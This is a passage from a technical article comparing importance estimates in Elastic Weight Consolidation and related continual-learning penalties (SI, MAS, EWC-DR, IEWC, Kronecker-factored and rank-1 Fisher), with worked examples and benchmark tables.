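Van de Ven suspects that this batched version is popular because of how PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks, handles gradients. Its ordinary batch operations return only a batch's combined gradient, so squaring each example's gradient separately means processing examples one at a time. Van de Ven found the batched version in the code of Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular continual-learning libraries, and concludes that it is probably the most common version in published research.

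### The results depend more on λ than on the formula

Van de Ven tested all five on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small colour photographs into five pairs. Both tests were task-incremental. Each figure is the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over 30 runs, at the best $\lambda$ for that version.

| Fisher version | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time on Split CIFAR-10 (seconds) |
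|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled label | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batched, 128 examples | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

On Split MNIST the choice makes almost no difference. On Split CIFAR-10 the exact version scores 1.6 points higher than the empirical Fisher. Van de Ven calls the exact computation substantially better, which is generous given that each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Even the worst version beats no penalty by almost 14 points, so most of the benefit comes from having some estimate of importance. The 500-example version has the best trade-off between accuracy and training time in the table. It added 41 seconds to training, compared with 345 for the full exact version, and scored only 0.3 points lower.

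The choice of formula had a much larger effect on $\lambda$, whose best value was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one. Much of this difference comes from cancellation. If two old examples have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, their squares average 1, but the batched version adds the gradients before squaring and gets 0, so it treats the weight as unimportant even though both examples depend on it. This happens all the time at the end of training, because the examples' gradients add up to roughly zero at a minimum of the loss.

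PyTorch's default loss averages over the batch, so code that computes the Fisher from it squares the batch's mean gradient. If the gradients in a batch of 128 are independent and average zero, the square of their mean is about 1/128 of the average square. Matching the penalty of the per-example version then takes a $\lambda$ 128 times as large. Someone who used a $\lambda$ from a paper with the exact Fisher in code with the batched one would get a penalty too weak to have much effect, and would conclude that EWC barely beats fine-tuning. Van de Ven advises researchers to describe how they compute the Fisher, not to reuse $\lambda$ from other papers, and to save time by using fewer examples instead of a cruder formula.

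### Credit along the training path

All five versions measure importance at a single point, after training on the old task has ended. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) proposed measuring it during training instead. The method, Synaptic Intelligence (SI), scores each weight by its contribution to the fall in the loss.

In a small training step, the loss changes by approximately the sum, over all weights, of each weight's slope times the distance it moved. SI keeps a running total of these products for each weight:

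$$\omega_i = -\sum_{t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(t)\, \big(\theta_i(t+1) - \theta_i(t)\big)$$

The minus sign makes the credit positive when the loss falls. When the task ends, SI divides the credit by the square of the total distance $\Delta_i$ that the weight moved:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. The penalty on the new task is $c \sum_i \Omega_i (\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$, where $c$ sets the penalty's strength, as $\lambda$ does in EWC. For later tasks, SI adds the new importances to the old ones.

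The two-weight example shows why SI divides by the squared distance each weight moved. The old loss was $\tfrac{1}{2}(10a^2 + 0.1b^2)$. Suppose training on the old task started at $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and moved in tiny steps to the minimum at zero. Weight $a$ reduced the loss by 5 and moved a distance of 1, so its importance is $5/1^2 = 5$. Weight $b$ reduced the loss by 0.2 and moved a distance of 2, so its importance is $0.2/2^2 = 0.05$. With $c = 1$ the penalty is $5a^2 + 0.05b^2$, which is exactly the old loss, and SI computes it without a second pass through the data.

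In this case SI and EWC agree because the curvature is the same everywhere and the weights don't interact. In a real network the curvature changes along the path, and Zenke and colleagues expect no simple relation between the two measures. They still found SI about as accurate on ten permuted MNIST tasks as EWC was in published results. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, with a separate output layer for each. With SI, the network did better than an unprotected one on every task but the last. It also did at least as well as networks trained from scratch on a single task, except on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many examples per class.

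When training starts from a pretrained model, SI may assign little importance to a weight that is vital to the old task, because the weight already has a good value and hardly moves during training.

### Sensitivity of the output

This objection to SI comes from Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*. Their own method, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), does not use the loss. It asks how much the network's output changes when a weight changes. Let $F(x)$ be the list of the network's outputs for input $x$, and $\|F(x)\|^2$ the sum of their squares. The importance is the average size of the slope of that sum over $N$ examples:

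$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial \|F(x_k)\|^2}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

MAS combines the outputs into a single number, so it needs only one gradient per example instead of one per output. It also avoids a problem with the loss, whose gradients are close to zero once training has gone well.

The formula contains no labels, so a user can compute it on any available inputs, including those the network receives after deployment. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that films from a fixed position. Its network doesn't need to remember how to handle other viewpoints, so computing importances on the camera's own footage would free the weights used for those viewpoints to learn new tasks. EWC could in principle do something similar with the exact or sampled Fisher, but most people use the empirical or batched versions, which need recorded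 labels.

### The square root of the Fisher

EWC derives its measure of importance from a Bayesian argument, SI from a path through weight space, and MAS from a heuristic about outputs. *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2022) showed that SI and MAS both roughly measure the square root of the Fisher information.

For SI, the reason is an unintended effect of training on small batches. A weight's credit for a step should be the slope of the full loss times the weight's movement. The full slope takes too much computation, so SI uses the slope from the current batch, which also determined the movement. Write that slope as $g + \sigma$, where $g$ is the true slope and $\sigma$ is the noise from using a small batch. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the credit should be $g(g + \sigma)$, which averages $g^2$. SI instead records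 $(g + \sigma)^2$, which averages $g^2 + \sigma^2$. If the true slope is 0.1 and the noise is typically about 1, SI records about 1.01 on average, when it should record 0.01.

In an earlier version, *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020), Benzing found that the part of SI's total credit due to noise was five to six times as large as the genuine part. The noise term is a sum of squared gradients, much like the empirical Fisher. SI's usual optimiser, Adam, divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, $v$. The credit is therefore proportional to $v / \sqrt{v} = \sqrt{v}$, and $v$ is a common approximation to the Fisher.

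When the network is confident, nearly all of the change in the squared output comes from the most probable class, and MAS reduces to the average absolute slope of that class's log-probability. The Fisher is the average squared slope. For slopes that follow a bell curve around zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of the average square, so MAS should be roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher. Across the weights of trained networks, Benzing found a correlation between the two of about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on CIFAR.

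Final accuracy, in per cent, supports this account. The permuted MNIST test had ten tasks, and the CIFAR test had the same six tasks that Zenke and colleagues used.

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SI with the noise term removed | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| SI with only the noise term | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
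| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Correcting SI to do what its inventors intended makes it worse, while keeping only the error makes it no worse or slightly better. The explanation also led to the correct prediction that larger batches would hurt SI because they have less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, SI's accuracy on CIFAR fell from 74.4% to 70.0%. A variant that estimates the square root of the Fisher directly scored 74.1% at the normal batch size and 74.4% at the larger one.

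Nobody has a good theoretical reason for the square root. It compresses the differences between weights, so a weight with 100 times the Fisher information gets only 10 times the stiffness. On these tests, the Fisher and its square root differ by at most 0.4 points. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports that, in three task-incremental tests, reusing the squared gradients the optimiser had already accumulated gave slightly better results than computing the Fisher separately. Both did much better than a penalty with the same stiffness for every weight. So knowing roughly which weights matter helps a lot, and refining the estimate seems to add a point or two, at least when the network is told the task or the labels stay the same.

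### Why well-fitted examples barely count

Two 2026 papers dispute that conclusion. Both start from a flaw in the empirical Fisher that grows more severe the better the network has learned the old task.

The slope of a label's log-probability with respect to the labelled class's logit is one minus that class's probability. With respect to any other class's logit, the slope is minus that other class's probability. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. Under the empirical Fisher, both logits then have a slope of size 0.01, so the squared slope is 0.0001.

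The true Fisher averages over both labels, weighted by the network's own probabilities. With probability 0.99 the label is the correct one, and the squared slope is 0.0001. With probability 0.01 it is the wrong one, and the squared slope is $0.99^2 = 0.9801$. The average is

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9801 = 0.0099$$

which is 99 times as large. At a probability of 0.999 the ratio is 999. The true Fisher also shrinks as the network becomes confident, but far more slowly. Almost all of its value comes from a label that the network considers very unlikely, which also explains why the sampled version is noisy. About 99 draws in 100 return 0.0001, and the other one returns 0.98.

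A larger $\lambda$ doesn't fix the problem, because the old examples' contributions don't all shrink by the same factor. If the network gives another old example's labelled class a probability of only 0.01, perhaps because the label is wrong, that example's squared slope is 0.98, so under the empirical Fisher it counts as much as 9,801 examples at 0.99. The springs then mostly protect whatever the network does on the examples it gets wrong.

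Chaudhry and colleagues defended the empirical Fisher by arguing that, at a good optimum, the network's probabilities approach the real distribution of labels, so the two versions should behave alike. This requires about one in every hundred examples with a probability of 0.99 to carry the other label, which would make the average of the empirical Fisher 0.0099 as well. But a large network can usually fit every training example, and then none of them carries the other label. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the conditions under which the two agree are unlikely in practice, and that the empirical Fisher doesn't generally capture the curvature of the loss. Zenke and colleagues give the extreme case of a quadratic loss, where the slope at the minimum is zero, so the empirical Fisher is zero too,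 however sharply the loss curves.

### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, propose a fix that takes one extra line of code. Before computing the importances, their method, EWC-DR, flips the sign of every logit:

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}$$

It then computes the squared gradients of the cross-entropy with these reversed probabilities and the recorded labels. Ordinary training doesn't change. In the two-class example, the correct class's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.01, the slope becomes 0.99, and the squared slope rises from 0.0001 to 0.98, so an example that the network fits well now counts heavily.

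Liu and Chang also criticise MAS, which they compute on the logits. The importance it assigns to a class's output weights grows with the absolute value of that class's logit. With logits of 5, 0 and −8, the third class has a probability of about two in a million, but MAS protects its weights more than those of the predicted class. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection.

Their formula can have the same fault. With these three logits, the reversed probabilities are almost exactly 0, 0 and 1, so the squared slopes are 1 for the first class, 0 for the second and 1 for the third. The very unlikely class therefore gets as much protection as the correct one. The effect is usually milder with many classes, because the reversed probability spreads over all the wrong ones. For CIFAR-100 training images of one class, Liu and Chang measured the total importance of the output weights for that class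 and four others. EWC-DR gave 41.4 to the correct class and at most 11.1 to any of the others, while MAS gave 25.5 to the correct class and at most 18.1 to any of the others.

The reported gains are large. In one class-incremental test on CIFAR-100, the network learned 50 classes and then five more tasks of ten classes each, without storing old images. Final accuracy was 14.61% for EWC, 35.37% for MAS and 50.23% for EWC-DR. The average of the accuracies measured after each task was 32.82% for EWC and 63.75% for EWC-DR.

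Liu and Chang also tested ViLT, a pretrained model that handles images and text together, on four tasks in a row. The second was NLVR2, in which the model judges whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. They measured forgetting as the share of a task's accuracy gain that the model later lost. After the fourth task, forgetting on NLVR2 was 90.66% with EWC and 27.48% with EWC-DR. Accuracy fell from 72.85% to 52.13% with EWC, which is close to guessing, and from 72.77% to 66.51% with EWC-DR. The model learned the fourth task equally well with both methods.

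How much of this comes from better importances depends on the baseline. Liu and Chang define EWC's importance with the recorded labels, which makes it the empirical Fisher. They built their CIFAR-100 code on PyCIL, and their pseudocode squares the gradient of a whole batch, so their plain EWC is probably the batched version, which needs by far the largest $\lambda$. They report a search over $\lambda$ for EWC-DR, which worked best with $\lambda$ between about 10,000 and 20,000 on one CIFAR-100 test, but they report no search for plain EWC.

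Some of EWC-DR's gain may come from a stronger penalty, which a larger $\lambda$ would also have given plain EWC. In the same measurement of output weights, the importance of the correct class was 0.219 under EWC and 41.38 under EWC-DR. With equal values of $\lambda$, the penalty on those weights would be almost 190 times as strong under EWC-DR. Van de Ven's results, where every version had its own best $\lambda$, suggest taking the effect of penalty strength seriously, although those tests were easier because the network was given the identity of the task.

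### Normalising each example

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) treats the same flaw differently. It starts from a new derivation of EWC that doesn't involve curvature, based on the requirement that training on the new task should leave the loss on each old example unchanged. If the weights move by a small amount $\delta$, the loss on example $n$ changes by about $g_n \cdot \delta$, where $g_n$ is that example's gradient. Squaring this change and averaging over the old examples gives exactly the EWC penalty with the full empirical Fisher matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal of this matrix.

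This derivation makes the flaw easier to see. When the network fits an example well, its loss is almost flat, so the output can change a lot while the loss barely changes, and the penalty does little to prevent this.

Wiest's method, improved EWC or IEWC, penalises the distance instead. Let $r_n$ be the gradient of example $n$'s loss with respect to the network's outputs. For a classifier, these are the logit slopes from the earlier calculation. IEWC divides each example's squared gradient by the squared length of $r_n$:

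$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{g_{n,i}^2}{\|r_n\|^2 + \tau}$$

The damping constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. Wiest set it to 1% of the median value of $\|r_n\|^2$. Because of the damping, examples that the network fits much better than the typical one still count for less, and a perfectly fitted example contributes nothing.

The table shows the squared slope of one logit in the two-class case, without damping. It gives the weight each method puts on a single old example.

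| Probability of the correct class | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | EWC-DR | IEWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.5 |

EWC-DR reverses the logits when it computes the empirical Fisher, which only makes sense for a classifier. IEWC instead gives every example the same weight, and it also works for losses other than cross-entropy.

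Wiest tested the mechanism by training a small two-class network on 512 points, 5% of which were deliberately mislabelled. The mislabelled points accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and about 5% under IEWC, in line with their share of the data.

### Testing the repairs

Wiest's most careful comparison of IEWC with EWC used ImageNet-R, whose 200 image classes a pretrained model learned in ten groups of 20. Wiest trained only small added matrices, as in LoRA. He rescaled each method's importances to average one, chose $\lambda$ on separate validation images, and repeated the test with ten class orders. Final accuracy was 64.16% for EWC with the empirical Fisher and 66.16% for IEWC, a gain of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Fine-tuning scored 28.08% and joint training 81.99%. EWC closed about two thirds of the gap between them, and IEWC closed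 about another 4%.

The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. Wiest fixed five candidate values of $\lambda$ in advance, and both methods did best at the largest, so a stronger penalty might have helped either one. In a single validation run, raising the damping from 1% of the median to the full median added another 2.6 points. That setting restores some of the uneven weighting that IEWC removes, so treating all examples equally may not be best.

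The true Fisher with sampled labels scored 64.77%, not clearly different from the empirical version's score. MAS scored 46.02%, 18 points below EWC, although it beat EWC by 21 points in Liu and Chang's CIFAR-100 test. The ranking of the measures evidently depends on the model, the data and the tuning.

Wiest compared IEWC with EWC on TRACE, a benchmark of language tasks, by training a language model with three billion weights on three tasks in every possible order. IEWC scored 0.11 points below EWC, with an interval from −1.48 to 1.27 for the difference. EWC scored 57.03%, barely above fine-tuning at 56.97% and well below joint training at 63.91%. Neither penalty helped, so the test cannot show which measure of importance is better.

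Wiest left EWC-DR out of this evaluation but included it in a broader study, where he chose each method's settings using the same scores he reports. This makes all the methods look better than they are, but it does at least give plain EWC its own $\lambda$.

| Test | Fine-tuning | EWC | EWC-DR | IEWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, accuracy (%) | 28.96 | 59.81 | 56.87 | 63.32 |
| TRACE, score (%) | 57.60 | 59.72 | 59.72 | 59.38 |
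| Image segmentation, overlap (%) | 9.17 | 9.46 | 30.80 | 46.78 |

EWC-DR does worse than plain EWC on ImageNet-R and ties with it on TRACE. The exception is segmentation, where the model labels every pixel of an image. The model learned 15 kinds of object and then five more, and was scored on the overlap between the predicted and correct regions. EWC scored barely higher than fine-tuning, and both repairs raised the score a great deal.

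Wiest also ran the three methods on CIFAR-100, the dataset on which Liu and Chang reported their largest gains, but told the network which task each image came from. EWC scored 56.2%, EWC-DR 59.3% and IEWC 59.8%, so the repairs raised accuracy by three to four points. When he replaced a quarter of the training labels with wrong ones, EWC fell to 27.7%, EWC-DR to 46.0% and IEWC to 53.2%.

The difference between three points and the 36 that Liu and Chang report probably has several causes. Their test did not identify each image's task, and their plain EWC may have had too weak a penalty. They also trained a network from scratch for 200 passes through the data. That was long enough to fit nearly every image, and the empirical Fisher should be at its worst then. In the ImageNet-R evaluation with separate validation images, Wiest made only two passes over each task, so many old examples would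 still have had sizeable gradients.

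## What does a diagonal quadratic penalty miss?

Better estimates of importance do not change the form of EWC's penalty, which is a separate spring on each weight. That form comes from the expansion behind the Laplace approximation. With $\delta = \theta - \theta^*_A$ for the change in the weights, the old loss in full is

$$L_A(\theta) = L_A(\theta^*_A) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

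where $g$ is the slope and $H$ the Hessian at the old weights. EWC makes three approximations. Dropping the higher-order terms treats the loss as quadratic. Dropping $g^\top \delta$ treats the old weights as an exact optimum. Dropping every off-diagonal entry of $H$ treats the weights as if they did not interact. Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, describe this whole family of methods as second-order approximations of the old loss, and their theory indicates that the accuracy of the Hessian matters.

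### When the weights move far

A quadratic approximation is reliable only near the point where it was made. For example, a model might have two classes and one weight $w$, which is the difference between the two logits. If the trained model gives an old example's correct class a probability of 0.99, $w$ is about 4.6 and the curvature of the loss there is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

If the new task pushes $w$ to 0, the model does no better than chance and the old loss rises by 0.68, but the quadratic term predicts a rise of 0.10. At $w = -4.6$, where the model is confidently wrong, the loss has risen by 4.6 in total and the quadratic term predicts 0.42. A larger $\lambda$ cannot correct both errors, because the penalty is too small by a factor of 6.5 at $w = 0$ and 11 at $w = -4.6$.

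Linear regression with squared error avoids this problem. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) points out that its Hessian does not depend on the weights, so a stored quadratic stays exact however far the weights move. For a neural network, one could in principle add a cubic term, but Wiest notes that the memory needed grows as the number of weights raised to the order of the approximation. For a million weights, a full cubic term would have up to $10^{18}$ entries.

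Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether stored curvature goes out of date. They trained a network on five image datasets in turn and compared stored curvature with curvature recomputed for every old task at the latest weights, which requires the old data. With a diagonal penalty, the average final accuracy was 82.55% with recomputed curvature and 82.71% with stored curvature. Using old estimates therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test, perhaps because the penalty kept the weights close to where the estimates were made.

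### When training stops early

The slope term disappears only if training on the old task reached a minimum. Suppose the old loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10a^2$ and training stopped at $a = 0.5$, short of the minimum at zero. Moving to $a = 1$ raises the old loss by 3.75, but EWC's penalty is only 1.25. Moving to zero lowers the old loss by 1.25, but the penalty is again 1.25, so EWC resists an improvement.

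Early stopping, which is common because it reduces overfitting, breaks the assumption that training ends at a minimum of the task's loss. The assumption also fails for every task learned under a penalty, since the weights then settle at a compromise between the penalty and the new task's loss. In the earlier two-weight example, the new task's loss still had a slope of −0.18 when training with EWC ended. Expanding that loss around the final weights as if they were a minimum introduces an error, which matters once a third task arrives.

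### When weights work together

The missing interactions cause trouble even when the loss is exactly quadratic and training reached the optimum. Suppose the old task has a single input, on which the network's output is $w_1 + w_2$. Training ended at $w = (1, 0)$, so the correct output is 1. With squared error, the full Fisher matrix and its diagonal are

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{diag}(F) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

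The full matrix gives the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2$, which is exactly the rise in the old loss. It is zero whenever one weight rises by as much as the other falls. The diagonal gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2)$, which is positive whenever either weight changes.

Now let the new task require $w_1 - w_2 = -1$. The point $(0, 1)$ solves both tasks, and the full penalty there is zero, so training reaches it. With the diagonal penalty and $\lambda = 1$, training minimises

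$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2 + 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left((w_1 - 1)^2 + w_2^2\right)$$

and stops at $(1/3, 2/3)$. The new output is −1/3 instead of −1. The old output is still exactly 1, as it would have been at $(0, 1)$, so the penalty held back the new task without protecting anything. Plain gradient descent would have done better in this case, because the new task happens to push the weights in exactly the direction that leaves the old output alone.

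The diagonal penalty can also protect too little. Suppose the new task requires $w_1 = 2$ instead. The point $(2, -1)$ solves both tasks, because the fall in $w_2$ offsets the rise in $w_1$. But under the diagonal penalty $w_2$ stays at 0, so with $\lambda = 1$ training stops at $(1.5, 0)$, where both outputs are wrong by 0.5. Changing $\lambda$ shifts error from one task to the other, but the two errors always add up to 1.

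The underestimate grows with the number of weights that act together. If 1,000 weights feed one sum and each rises by 0.01, the output changes by 10 and the loss on the old task rises by 50, but the diagonal penalty is 0.05.

### Keeping the interactions within a layer

A full Fisher matrix is too large to store, but the part that belongs to one layer has a structure that makes it much cheaper. Let $a$ be the layer's inputs and $h = Wa$ its outputs before the fixed function. Changing the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, changes $h_i$ in proportion to $a_j$. For a single example, the second derivatives of the loss are therefore

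$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ij}\,\partial W_{kl}} = a_j a_l \, \mathcal{H}_{ik}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs. Two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, determine the whole block. Mathematicians call this combination a Kronecker product.

Ritter and colleagues used this structure to build a penalty by averaging the input matrix and the output matrix separately over the old examples and multiplying the averages. The result is exact for one example, but for many it assumes that the two matrices vary independently. The penalty also ignores interactions between layers. If $Q$ is the averaged input matrix, $\mathcal{H}$ now stands for the averaged output matrix, and $\Delta W$ is the change in the layer's weights, the penalty's gradient is $\mathcal{H}\,\Delta W\,Q$, which a program can compute without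 building the large block. In the example with one old input, the method reproduces the full Fisher exactly and finds $(0, 1)$.

The first layer of their permuted MNIST network had 784 inputs and 100 outputs, or 78,400 weights. Its full block would have about 6.1 billion entries. The two small matrices together have about 625,000, eight times as many as the diagonal.

This network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, learned 50 permutations in a row. With the Kronecker penalty, its average accuracy stayed above 90%, almost as high as with joint training and well above the diagonal versions. Ritter and colleagues also use the best $\lambda$ to test the approximation, since an accurate one should work best at $\lambda = 1$. The Kronecker version worked best at $\lambda = 3$, so it still underestimated how strongly the old data constrained the weights. At that setting, the network did about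 equally well on the first and latest tasks, which it did not do at any $\lambda$ with the diagonal penalty.

The final accuracies (%) on the five image datasets show where the gain comes from. The network learned the datasets in the order of the rows, with a separate output layer for each.

| Dataset | Synaptic Intelligence | EWC (diagonal) | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.27 | 97.83 | 97.17 |
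| notMNIST | 79.12 | 94.73 | 94.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.61 | 89.13 | 90.36 |
| SVHN | 77.44 | 79.80 | 85.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.61 | 53.29 | 59.11 |
| Average | 77.21 | 82.96 | 85.40 |

EWC preserved performance on the early datasets about as well as the Kronecker version did. Almost all of the difference was on the last two datasets, where the Kronecker version was nearly six points better. As in the first two-weight case, the diagonal penalty blocked changes that would have been harmless.

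The advantage isn't always this large. The Kronecker version was only slightly better than the diagonal when the same researchers split MNIST into digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, with one output layer for all ten digits.

### Rotating the weights

Another approach keeps the diagonal penalty but changes the coordinates. In the example, let $s = (w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $d = (w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The old output depends only on $s$, so the Fisher matrix in these coordinates is diagonal, with entries 2 and 0. Ordinary EWC on $s$ and $d$ then does not penalize changes in $d$, and it finds $(0, 1)$.

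In *Rotate your Networks*, Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018) apply this idea to each layer. They compute one rotation from the layer's inputs and another from the gradients at its outputs, and place them around the weight matrix as two fixed layers. The network still computes the same function, but training on the new task updates the rotated weights. Afterwards, they multiply the three matrices back into one and compute new rotations for the next task.

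The rotations and the Kronecker method both rely on the assumption that a layer's inputs and output gradients are independent. If this held exactly, each layer's rotated Fisher matrix would be diagonal and the two methods would give the same penalty. In one small layer of a network trained on MNIST, rotation raised the diagonal's share of the Fisher matrix's energy, a measure of its overall size, from 40.8% to 74.4%.

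Liu and colleagues split each dataset into two halves and tested the network without indicating which half an image came from. Average accuracy rose from 89.3% with EWC to 93.1% with rotation on MNIST, from 37.5% to 42.5% on CIFAR-100, from 45.3% to 48.4% on photographs of 200 bird species, and from 50.4% to 52.5% on photographs of 40 human actions.

The gap was wider when the human actions were split into four tasks, with a final average accuracy of 23.0% for EWC and 37.2% for the rotated version. However, accuracy on the first task fell from 81.5% right after the network learned it to 0.0% with EWC and 12.0% with rotation. Handling interactions better therefore reduced forgetting in this setting but did not come close to stopping it.

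### A single direction in diffusion models

A Fisher matrix may also be simple enough to store almost whole. In the two-weight example, it is the outer product of the vector $(1, 1)$ with itself, so it has rank 1. Two numbers describe it completely, and storing only its diagonal also takes two. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found that the Fisher matrix of diffusion models is close to rank 1.

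A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. In training, it receives an image with noise mixed in and has to predict the noise. When the input is nearly all noise, the best prediction is simply the input itself times a fixed number $\gamma$. Suppose the network has almost learned this, so that its output is $c(\theta)\,x$ for any input $x$, with the scale $c$ slightly off. The squared error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(c - \gamma)^2 \|x\|^2$, and its gradient is

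$$(c - \gamma)\,\|x\|^2\,\nabla_\theta\, c$$

Only $\|x\|^2$ depends on the example. Every example therefore pushes the weights in the same direction, and the Fisher matrix has rank 1.

Wang and colleagues make a more general argument by treating the network as a matrix $A$ acting on the input $x$. The gradient for $A$ is $(A - \gamma I)\,xx^\top$. Their proof replaces $xx^\top$ with $\|x\|^2$ times the identity matrix, which is wrong for any input with more than one pixel. The replacement might be nearly right for a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights at every position in the image and so adds up the contributions of many noisy patches, but the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

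One study trained a diffusion model small enough to compute its full Fisher matrix, using 1,024 examples at each of nine noise levels. The largest eigenvalue, which measures the curvature in the steepest direction, was typically 10 to 100 times the next largest. Keeping only the diagonal gave a relative error near 1.0 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. The pattern depends on the training objective. In a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator, the top direction accounted for only about 50% of the total, compared with roughly 99% for the diffusion model at high noise.

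Their penalty stores the average gradient $\mu$ and one scaling factor $c^\star$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\, c^\star \left( \mu^\top (\theta - \theta^*_A) \right)^2$$

The average gradient is zero at an exact optimum, so this method depends on training having stopped slightly short of one. It takes its direction from the remaining gradient, which EWC ignores.

In the main experiment, a model learned to generate new classes of images over a sequence of tasks, with five tasks of two classes each on three of the datasets and 20 tasks of 50 classes each on ImageNet. The score is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Some versions also used replay, in which the previous model generates images of old classes and the new model learns to match the previous model's noise predictions on them.

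| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 102.6 | 104.0 | 115.4 | 265.9 |
| Diagonal EWC | 62.2 | 99.9 | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-1 EWC | 65.2 | 96.9 | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Replay | 10.1 | 19.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal EWC | 14.3 | 27.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and rank-1 EWC | 7.6 | 15.4 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Joint training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

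Without replay, the rank-1 penalty was little better than the diagonal one, and on CIFAR-10 both were worse than fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks' good solutions barely overlap unless replay brings them together. If so, no penalty that holds the weights near the old solution would work well on its own, however accurate its curvature estimate.

Combined with replay, the rank-1 penalty gave the best result on every dataset. Its advantage over the diagonal penalty is less clear, because both used $\lambda = 15{,}000$. At that value, adding the diagonal penalty to replay made the scores worse. A small enough $\lambda$ would have done at least about as well as replay alone, which is the case $\lambda = 0$. Wang and colleagues also tried penalties of rank 2 to 5 on two datasets. These scored worse than rank 1 on both, but their estimates came from a different and less reliable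 procedure.

### How much curvature is enough?

Most of the theory concerns linear models, where the quadratic and optimum assumptions can hold exactly and the only question is how much of the Hessian to keep. *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (Heckel, 2021) shows that if the model is linear in its weights, the loss is squared error and the penalty uses the full curvature with $\lambda = 1$, then learning tasks one at a time gives exactly the same result as joint training. But the curvature comes from a matrix with one row per old example and one column per weight, and for a large model storing this matrix takes more memory than storing the old data.

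Heckel therefore compresses the rows into $s$ random mixtures of them. For two linear tasks, he proves that the result is close to that of joint training if $s$ is large compared with the effective rank of the old matrix, which is roughly the number of directions that matter to the old data. He proves a similar bound for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, where networks behave almost linearly. The compression saves space only if the old data have few important directions. If the inputs vary equally in all $d$ dimensions, $s$ must be about $d$, so the stored vectors take about as much space as the full Hessian.

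One experiment kept a network's random features fixed and trained only the output weights. The network learned the digits in pairs and had to choose among all the digits seen so far. EWC failed, but 100 mixtures per task did almost as well as joint training. Even for a single output, each mixture has 4,704 numbers, so 100 of them take as much space as the pixels of 600 digit images. A fair comparison would be with a replay method that stores 600 images per task.

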